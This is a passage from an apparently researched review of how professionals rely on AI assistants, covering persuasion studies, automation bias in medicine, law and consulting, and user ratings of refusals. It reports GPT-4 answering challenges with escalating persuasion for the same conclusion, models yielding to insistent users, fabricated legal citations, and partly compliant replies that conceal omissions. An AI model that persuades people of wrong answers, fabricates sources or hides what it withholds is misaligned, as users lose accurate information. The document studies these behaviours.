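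GPT-4 might have written persuasively even if the consultants hadn't challenged it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five language models in everyday conversations where nobody had asked to be persuaded. The models used persuasive strategies in virtually all of the conversations, mainly appeals to logic and numerical evidence. This makes it less likely that the consultants' experience was peculiar to GPT-4. It also means that persuasion after a challenge is weak evidence that the challenge caused it.

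The escalation has another possible explanation. Consultants who were satisfied with the first reply had no reason to write again, so the later replies all went to people with unresolved objections. Those people probably asked harder questions, which usually need longer answers with more evidence.

The categories are also broad. If an apology counts as an appeal to credibility, praise as an appeal to emotion and data as an appeal to logic, then almost any useful reply counts as persuasion. If a consultant wrongly disputes a correct growth rate, a good assistant should show the calculation and stand by the figure, yet the researchers could classify that reply as an appeal to logic. Skills4Good AI says that all 132 challenges led to escalation. That 100% rate might reflect how consistently GPT-4 behaved, but it might also reflect a low threshold for classifying a reply as persuasion.

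Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, considers the ancient categories outdated and points out that the model dates from 2023. He suggests that GPT-4 was responding much as people do when asked to validate an answer. He also doubts that the business case has one correct answer. In the 2023 experiment, human markers and GPT-4 agreed on the scoring in over 95% of cases. This shows that they could tell whether a note named the approved brand, but not that the other brands were indefensible. If two brands were reasonable choices, some of the defences that look like manipulation were just one side of a disagreement.

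These objections don't undermine the basic observation that when consultants asked GPT-4 to check its work, it often gave a longer argument for the same conclusion. The study gives much weaker support to the claim that more checking makes an assistant more persuasive and leads professionals into error.

### Why a flood of facts persuades

Experiments on political persuasion show that a fact-heavy reply can change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) compared several ways of making language models more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues.

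Of the prompting strategies tested, instructing the model to fill its case with facts and evidence worked best. It was about 27% more persuasive than simply instructing the model to persuade, so it would move opinion by about 12.7 points if the simple instruction moved it by 10. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%. Tailoring the message to the individual had a smaller effect.

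The researchers also checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the fact-heavy instruction, compared with about 78% under the others. A model that has to produce more facts may run out of reliable ones, so this doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

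More claims also take longer to check. Suppose one reply makes 5 claims, 78% of them accurate, and another makes 20, 62% of them accurate. On average, the short reply contains about one false claim and the long one between seven and eight. At two minutes per claim, the short reply takes 10 minutes to check and the long one takes 40. A consultant with an hour for the whole task could reasonably check all of the short reply, but would probably have to accept much of the long one unchecked.

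Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, provide further evidence that quantity matters. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, they compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, had hours of live practice, and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

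The researchers then gave the experts a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI system would have said at important moments. The AI system kept its advantage over the coached experts, who matched it only when it had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length.

That comparison is more informative than a correlation between facts and persuasion, because the researchers changed how much the AI systems could write and saw their advantage disappear. But they limited speed and length together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that the AI systems did not win by finding arguments no human could think of.

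In the final experiment, the AI system was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Because donating costs people money, this result is more relevant to work than a change of opinion in a survey.

### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

Political opinions usually can't be scored as right or wrong, so these experiments can't show how often a persuasive assistant leads people into error. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) measured this with a quiz in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants discussed each question with a persuader, either a human who could earn a cash bonus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others.

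| The persuader argued for | Participants chose that answer with the AI model | With a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| A wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

The 88.6% includes people who would have got the question right on their own. A fairer comparison is with people who took the quiz without a persuader. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy by about 8 points in each direction.

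Participants chose the AI model's answer 43 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they didn't follow it blindly. With human persuaders the gap was 50 points, which means people were somewhat worse at telling good arguments from bad when the arguments came from the model. The model's advantage over human persuaders was also about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones, partly because humans were already getting 85% of people to choose the right answer, which left little room to improve.

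Some comparisons favour AI systems less clearly. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models matched human persuaders, with results that depended on the content, structure and style of the message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements, which are much weaker opponents than champion debaters and can't respond to objections. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so GPT-4's behaviour at BCG may not be typical of all assistants.

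### From campaigns and quizzes to work

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the AI system to change someone's mind, but the consultants' GPT-4 had no such instruction. An assistant that defends its first answer without being told to persuade may be less effective, so the effect sizes above are not estimates of what happens at work.

The participants were also unusually attentive. Moody points out in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* that they spent an average of 14 minutes in conversation, which may be far more than most people give to opposing views in daily life. This objection is weaker for professional work, because consultants can easily spend 14 minutes on a problem with an assistant, and they start the conversation wanting its help.

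A professional can usually check an answer against a spreadsheet, statute or patient record, and knows the subject better than someone answering a trivia question. Both should make persuasion harder. But consultants who ask an assistant to check its figures expect an honest check, so they may be less guarded than people in a political conversation, who know they are hearing one side of an argument.

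The effect of quantity is the result most likely to carry over to professionals, because it depends on people having limited time to read and check, as professionals do. The size of the effect at work is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to have professionals record a first judgement, challenge an assistant that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and then decide, while varying the length of the assistant's replies at random.

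### Two opposite failures

GPT-4's behaviour at BCG seems to contradict the tests in which assistants drop correct answers when a user keeps insisting. Ferrazzi and Smith discuss both problems together in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, a commentary for technology executives. In both cases, the user can tell little from the assistant's reaction about who is right.

Suppose a consultant challenges 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and has no other evidence about any of them. The table compares three invented assistants.

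| Assistant | Right answers it keeps | Wrong answers it keeps | Chance its first answer was right if it holds firm | Chance its first answer was right if it backs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Yielding | 14 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Responsive to evidence | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 91% | 23% |

The stubborn assistant keeps 90% of its answers and the yielding one keeps 20%, whether those answers are right or wrong, so the chance that the first answer was right stays at 70% however either assistant reacts to the challenge. Only the third assistant's reaction is informative, because it keeps most of its right answers and drops most of its wrong ones.

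A consultant who always accepts the stubborn assistant's final position keeps 27 wrong answers that a challenge should have removed. One who does the same with the yielding assistant loses 56 right answers by questioning them. The first may conclude that the answer has survived a hard test, and the second that their own doubts were justified. Both are likely to be more confident than before, without having learned anything new.

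Real assistants won't match any row exactly, and users can't easily tell which one theirs resembles. Asking the assistant why it held firm or backed down doesn't help much, because the explanation comes from the same assistant, so evidence from outside the conversation is more useful.

No experiment has established when an assistant will defend an answer and when it will drop it. The explanations that follow are inferences from comparing separate studies.

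The assistant's reaction may depend on what the user asks for. Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its advice, and a request for justification invites more reasons for the same conclusion. In the tests where models gave way, a simulated user kept arguing for a particular alternative, which gave the model something else to agree with. Naveed and Fain's results lend some support to this explanation, since merely questioning an answer changed it far less often than sustained argument did. But some consultants disagreed with GPT-4 outright and it still defended its advice, so this can't be the whole explanation.

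The kind of question may also matter. A model that abandons its answer to a multiple-choice question has only a few other options. A recommendation about clothing brands can rest on growth, margins, customer loyalty or market size, so the model can nearly always offer another argument when one fails. If that is the reason, persuasion bombing should be more common in strategy, law and policy than in arithmetic. The models and their training also differed between the studies, which could explain the whole contrast.

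An assistant can show both tendencies in one reply. GPT-4 told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and then repeated its recommendation, agreeing with the objection but ignoring its implications. A consultant listening for agreement would have heard it and might not have noticed that the advice had not changed.

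## How far trained professionals yield

Most participants in the experiments on confidence and agreement were students or members of the public. Professionals working in their own field should be harder to mislead, and some have also been trained in how AI systems go wrong. Researchers have tested doctors, consultants and future army officers, and found that experience often makes people yield less but rarely stops them from yielding altogether. Professionals also reject a good deal of correct advice, and this sometimes hurts their results more than accepting wrong advice does.

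### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources, but didn't have to.

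Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The cases came in random order, so physicians couldn't predict where the errors would be.

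| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The reasoning score covers the three possible diagnoses a physician listed, the findings for and against each one, the physician's choice of the most likely diagnosis, and up to three proposed next steps. According to a copy of the registration published by Syfrah (2025), the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, and each other correct entry earned one. A physician who chose the wrong top diagnosis lost a large part of the score, even if the rest of the answer was good.

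About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those participants, the harm to them was greater than the averages suggest. Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, and have since tested nudges to reduce it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

### What a comparison with good advice leaves out

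Because the trial had no group without AI, its result is harder to interpret. In the three altered cases, the physicians given wrong advice also missed the correct advice the other group received. Even a physician who noticed every planted error would have gone without that help.

Suppose physicians get 60% of these diagnoses right on their own and 90% right with correct advice. If they ignore every planted error and use their own judgement instead, they will get 90% right on the three unaltered cases and 60% right on the three altered ones, or 75% overall. The trial would show a loss of 15 points compared with correct advice on all six cases, even though the wrong advice had misled nobody. The trial's actual simple difference in top diagnoses was 14.4 points.

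Nobody measured how these physicians would have done alone, but the published averages allow a rough comparison. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, physicians averaged about 62% on those cases, since 62% and 90.5% average to roughly 76%. The same calculation for the reasoning score also gives about 62%. In another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with similar training but no language model scored 42.6%.

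On that comparison, faulty advice was better than none, perhaps because a recommendation with a planted error still listed some useful findings and next steps. The comparison is loose, because the two trials had different participants and may have used different cases and scoring, but it casts doubt on attributing all 14 points to harm from deference. To isolate that harm, Qazi and colleagues would have needed a group without AI, or a first diagnosis from each physician before the advice appeared.

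The errors may also have affected the other three cases. A physician who caught a mistake in one case might have distrusted good advice in the next, and the lost accuracy would then come from relying on the assistant too little.

The trial established that the physicians' work got worse when the assistant's advice did, and that 20 hours of training did not enable them to make up the difference. We can't tell from it whether the training helped, because all the physicians had it. The size of the loss also depends on how often the assistant was wrong, which was in three of the six cases. An average loss of 14 points across the six cases amounts to 28 points per altered case, so if the assistant made such errors in one case in ten, the average loss would be about 3 points.

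A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals provides better evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that incorrect AI recommendations in the study pushed accuracy well below its level without AI. According to the review, correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure is probably an odds ratio, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

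### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

An earlier experiment compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

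| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They correctly read between five and six of the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category, while the inexperienced readers got between two and three right. The inexperienced readers also moved further towards the AI's suggestion when it was too high.

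Experience therefore helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, although five people are a small group for estimating how much. When the suggested category was correct, radiologists in all three groups did about equally well, but they still chose a different category roughly one time in five.

This experiment also had no unaided readings, so readers might have made some of the mistakes on the 12 misleading images anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions came from the researchers rather than a working product. An AI system that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would also be unlikely to stay in use for long. The drop of 37 to 60 points measures how strongly a suggestion can influence a reader who has reason to trust it, but gives little indication of how many patients a real system would harm.

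### Where experience protects

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare how the same doctors read the same scans with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice. When the AI system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

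This is the clearest case of experience cancelling the effect, but judging by the counts, each group had only three readers. Another small study had a similar result. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents at two levels of training assessed invented breast-imaging cases. The more senior residents had about one eleventh the odds of showing automation bias. If half of the junior residents' decisions had shown it, about 8% of the senior residents' decisions would have.

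Experience has protected people less in other kinds of work. The recruiters in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study did worse with a better AI system, mainly because the more experienced ones stopped making an effort. In the pathology study, experienced experts relied on the AI system less, but they were not necessarily better at choosing when to rely on it.

One explanation is that experienced radiologists have seen hundreds of real aneurysms and learned which suspicions turned out to be right, so they can check a marked one at a glance. Experienced recruiters rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done, so experience may have taught them less about when a recommendation is wrong. No study has tested this explanation, but it fits the wider pattern that people learn to judge advice only where they find out who was right.

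Doctors are also poorly placed to notice the problem in themselves. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the tool on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy.

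### Consultants with a task beyond GPT-4

The best evidence from business is the 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report that GPT-4 helped consultants complete 12% more ordinary product-development tasks, finish them 25% faster and produce results that graders rated more than 40% better.

In the other task, consultants had to choose between three clothing brands and notice details in the interviews that changed the meaning of the spreadsheet. About 84% of consultants without AI recommended the right brand, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also had a short training session on how to use it. On average, having GPT-4 made consultants 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

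Unlike the Qazi and Dratsch trials of wrong medical advice, this experiment had a group without AI, so it could show that consultants did worse with AI than without it. Consultants who could probably have solved the problem themselves got it wrong because they had help. The training result suggests that not all instruction protects people, since learning to use a tool better may also encourage them to use it where they shouldn't. But the session covered working with GPT-4 generally, and a course focused on its mistakes might do better.

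The researchers chose a problem that would expose GPT-4's weakness, so the 19-point figure doesn't apply to consulting work in general. Current models might solve that problem, but consultants would still have difficulty telling which of two demanding tasks to do themselves.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers provide the best-documented failures outside the laboratory. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, a lawyer had relied on ChatGPT for a filing, and the court found made-up precedents in it. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such material, lists ten invented cases in that filing. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, recalls that he had expected the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake (Willison, 2025).

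The database had 116 cases from 12 countries in late May 2025 and 712 cases by 29 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the latest available count, 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The database therefore grew by nearly three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by more than five a day in the first half of 2026.

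These numbers don't measure how many lawyers trusted a chatbot. The database includes cases where a court only suspected AI use, as eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) notes, and many filings come from people representing themselves. It also omits invented citations that nobody noticed. Courts hear so many cases that even the full total would be a tiny share of them, as Social Science Space points out about an earlier count. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opposing lawyers now looking for fakes. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the total without knowing how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

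The cases still tell us something about checking, because citations are among the easiest things in law to verify. Searching a case database takes about a minute and nearly always shows whether a case exists, while the penalty for citing a fake one can be severe. In a British case from November 2025, the tribunal referred a lawyer to a professional regulator over one fabricated and four misrepresented authorities. By the formula for when checking is worthwhile, a lawyer should look up every citation even if only one in several hundred is false.

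Lawyers who skip the search have therefore probably not considered whether it is worth the effort. A citation with a name, a court and a year normally means that somebody has already found the case, so it may look like proof that the check has been done. Specialised tools don't remove the problem. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites research in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. These systems probably make errors harder to spot, because a search will confirm that a real case exists even if it doesn't support the argument.

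### Programmers and officer cadets

The evidence on programmers is mainly self-reported. For *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. Many said they turned to a language model before looking at documentation or asking a colleague, but still checked its output.

The survey relied on self-reports and was meant to collect a range of experiences, not to estimate how common each one is, so it can't show whether junior programmers rely on assistants more than senior ones. Juniors might rely on them more because they know less and so are less able to spot faults, but seniors might delegate more because they feel able to catch any faults.

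The largest study on national security, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. They identified aircraft, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and people with the most knowledge and experience fell between the two. A short introduction to AI could therefore make people more likely to over-rely on it, as the result of the consultants' training session also hints.

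Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less likely both to over-rely on AI and to reject it without good reason. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and on high-stakes decisions may explain this, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it.

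Other differences could explain the result. The cadets answered in May 2025, while the public survey dates from June 2023 or earlier, and in between millions of people had found out for themselves that chatbots make things up. Fewer than half the invited cadets took part. They were also students, years away from when they might have to identify a real aircraft, and neither study tested officials or serving officers.

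Military crews have made the mistake of trusting automated systems too much and also of trusting them too little. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because the system failed to identify aircraft correctly and crews were used to leaving it on automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

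### Physicians who do worse than their chatbot

Doctors have also made a mistake like the *Vincennes* crew's. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 American physicians work through up to six difficult cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4, and half had only their usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

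Physicians with GPT-4 could have gained up to 18 points by copying its best answers, but gained about two. Results did not clearly differ between residents and fully qualified doctors.

The physicians may never have seen the excellent answers GPT-4 gave when the researchers prompted it, so we can't conclude that they rejected them. The researchers gave GPT-4 the full text of each case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and most used such tools less than weekly. A doctor who asks only about one symptom gets a narrower answer than one who pastes in the whole case. GPT-4's score on its own also comes from only three runs on six cases, and its advantage over the physicians without GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

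A later trial by some of the same researchers, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), makes these explanations easier to separate. It used the same cases and scoring, but with a version of GPT-4 built to always analyse the whole case. The model then set its conclusions beside the physician's, marked where they disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Some of the 70 physicians saw the model's analysis first, while others had to write down their own before seeing it.

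| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% to 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% to 90% |

Physicians who were guaranteed to see a full analysis achieved roughly half to four fifths of the possible gain, compared with about a ninth in the earlier trial. Much of the shortfall in the earlier trial therefore probably arose because physicians failed to get good advice out of the chatbot. The physicians in Pakistan, who had learned to write prompts, also achieved about 70% of the possible gain, though they started from a much lower score and had more to gain. Training may be more useful for getting good answers than for catching bad ones.

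After the physicians who answered first saw the AI system's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one, though some of the improvement may have come from simply taking a second look. In the cases that got worse, the physicians were either led astray or talked themselves out of a good answer.

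The order also affected the AI's analysis. In a sample of cases where the physician went first, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the supposedly independent AI analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI system went first. The system seems to have picked up the physicians' ideas from what they had typed, so a doctor who takes its agreement as confirmation from a second opinion is partly seeing their own ideas repeated.

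### Giving a good prediction too little weight

The physicians in Goh's trial may not have seen good advice, but radiologists in another experiment did. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's estimated probabilities for chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses, while access to the patient's clinical history did.

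Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reader who correctly combined the AI prediction with the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists gave the AI prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image and so tended to be wrong about the same patients.

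The standard rule for averaging two estimates assumes that their errors are independent. If they are correlated, the rule becomes

best weight on advice = (a² − r × a × b) / (a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b)

where a is the typical size of the person's own errors, b that of the advice's errors, and r the correlation between them. Take a radiologist whose errors are typically twice as large as the AI system's, so that a = 2 and b = 1. With independent errors the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5 it is (4 − 1)/(5 − 2), or 1, and the radiologist should simply adopt the system's estimate. The radiologist's own reading then adds nothing, because whatever it gets right is already in the better estimate.

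This casts doubt on the usual advice that a professional should always have the final say. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI system alone. That would require knowing beforehand which cases the system handles well, and patients and courts would have to accept diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed.

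### Giving up after one mistake

Professionals may also discount an AI system because they have seen it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, participants chose whether to tie their reward to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do. Before choosing, some watched the model make forecasts, some watched the human, some watched both, and the rest watched neither.

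Dietvorst and colleagues studied a model that was better than a human but made visible mistakes. People who had watched it were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence faster in the model than in a human who made the same mistake. The participants were not professionals judging their own work, and the model only gave numbers. People might more easily forgive an assistant that apologises and explains itself.

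This finding and the mammography study, in which the first wrong suggestion followed ten correct ones in a row, together suggest that the same person could over-rely on a system or abandon it depending on which errors come to light. A lawyer may keep trusting an assistant whose invented precedents nobody has noticed, then refuse to use it at all after a judge finds one. In both cases, the lawyer still doesn't know which of the assistant's answers to check.

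### Which mistake costs more

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while results tended to be better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

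When people outperformed the AI system, the combination usually beat both, but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone. The meta-analysis compared scores and did not count how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, but a simple example shows how the balance between those errors can shift.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a professional and an AI assistant make independent errors, with one right 90% of the time and the other 75%. When they disagree, the professional accepts 60% of the assistant's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice.

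| Who is right more often | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | 90 | 30 | 855 |
| The professional | 30 | 90 | 855 |

The professional behaves identically in both rows. Rejecting good advice does three times as much damage when the AI system is stronger, because there is more of it to reject, and accepting bad advice does three times as much when the professional is stronger, because there is more of it to accept. In both rows, the pair scores below the 900 that the better party would have scored alone. In the experiments where people were stronger, the combination gained, so those people must have been better at choosing which advice to take than the professional in the example.

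This helps reconcile the findings from GPT-4. Its advice was poor on the clothing brands, where consultants followed it too far, and very good on Goh's medical cases, where physicians benefited little from it. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis are older than today's assistants, since Vaccaro and colleagues included nothing published after June 2023. As assistants improve, more of the mistakes should come from professionals overruling good advice, even if their habits stay the same. The assistants' wrong answers will be rarer, and the professionals who have to catch them will have had less practice.

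## How users rate an assistant that refuses

An assistant can also decline to give advice. The user then has no advice to accept or overrule, but must still judge whether the refusal is sound, often from the assistant's stated reason alone.

### Three grounds for refusing

An assistant may refuse because a rule forbids the task, such as explaining how to break into a computer. It may also refuse because it can't do the task, such as opening a client's files, or because it doesn't know enough to answer reliably. *Cannot or Should Not?* divides refusals more simply into what a model should not do and what it cannot do, and criticises existing classifications for often covering only the "should not" cases.

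The reason an assistant gives for refusing matters to a professional because it affects what they can do next. If the assistant cites a rule, a tax adviser can question whether it applies. If the assistant can't open a file, the adviser can paste in the text. If it lacks the knowledge, the adviser has to look elsewhere. But the stated reason is generated text, and it may not describe what caused the refusal.

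Some requests call for something between an answer and a refusal. In *The Art of Saying No*, Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue that models should also decline to go along with some requests that are safe. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a plainer account of the same work, gives the example of a user who asks for the names of Earth's two moons. A direct answer would spread a falsehood, so the assistant should explain that Earth has only one moon.

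### Brief refusals and fuller ones

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. One of their two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that policy ruled out. Participants found the baseline style, a brief denial with no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

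Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added one of their own. They had 480 participants rate eight replies each, for a total of 3,840 request-reply pairs. Each request seemed harmless, such as one for some classic jokes, but came with a harmless or harmful motive for the participant to adopt. For the jokes, the participant was either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wanted to use them against particular groups.

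Some replies met the request in full. Others refused flatly, refused with an explanation, or refused and offered something related (redirection). The new strategy was partial compliance, which gave general information on the topic but left out specific details the user could act on. The table shows how many points lower each strategy scored than a full answer on seven-point scales.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
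|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | −2.36 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | −1.45 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | −1.71 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | −0.62 |

Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal on all four measures, and raised frustration less than half as much. Explaining a refusal made it seem much more transparent but only somewhat more satisfying, presumably because participants still didn't have an answer.

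### A reply that hides what it leaves out

Zheng and colleagues wrote the partly compliant replies to sound cooperative but stay vague, and did not mention in them that anything was missing. Participants still rated these replies at least as transparent as refusals that gave reasons. Participants saw only one reply to each request, so they had no fuller answer to compare it with. The transparency scores therefore measure only how open a reply seemed.

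Users rate partial answers highly in surveys, but at work such an answer can cause an error of omission. A pharmacist who asks about a dangerous combination of drugs might get only a few general remarks about interactions. If the assistant doesn't mention that it left out the specific doses, the pharmacist may take the reply as complete and stop looking.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test an assistant that gives the same general information but states what it has withheld. The closest approach they tested was redirection, which openly declines and then offers related material. It lost nearly twice as many satisfaction points as partial compliance. Some of the appeal of partial compliance may therefore come from concealing the refusal, although the redirecting replies also gave less information on the topic itself.

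Current training doesn't seem to favour partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used it less often than the other kinds of refusal. They also tested how five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, score replies. These systems often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusal strategies, and several ranked flat refusals highest when the user's motive was harmful.

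Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance. That is true if the models are judged by what users like. But participants were most satisfied with full answers even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive, so a reward model that copied their ratings would favour helping people with such motives. Developers still have to decide separately how much harm a vague answer could do.

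### How much the user's motive mattered

The motive affected ratings much less than the reply did. For ethical appropriateness, the reply's strategy explained about 22% of the variation and the motive well under 1%. Zheng and colleagues also found that ratings depended most on how well a reply matched what participants expected. This finding is less informative than it looks, because participants rated the match and their satisfaction on the same form, and the two ratings measure nearly the same thing.

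Half the participants received refusals only when their motive was harmful, and the other half only when it was harmless. Zheng and colleagues report that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to being refused, but adding up all the terms in their regression implies the opposite for satisfaction. The table gives the results in points relative to a full answer to someone with a harmless motive.

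| Reply | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 |
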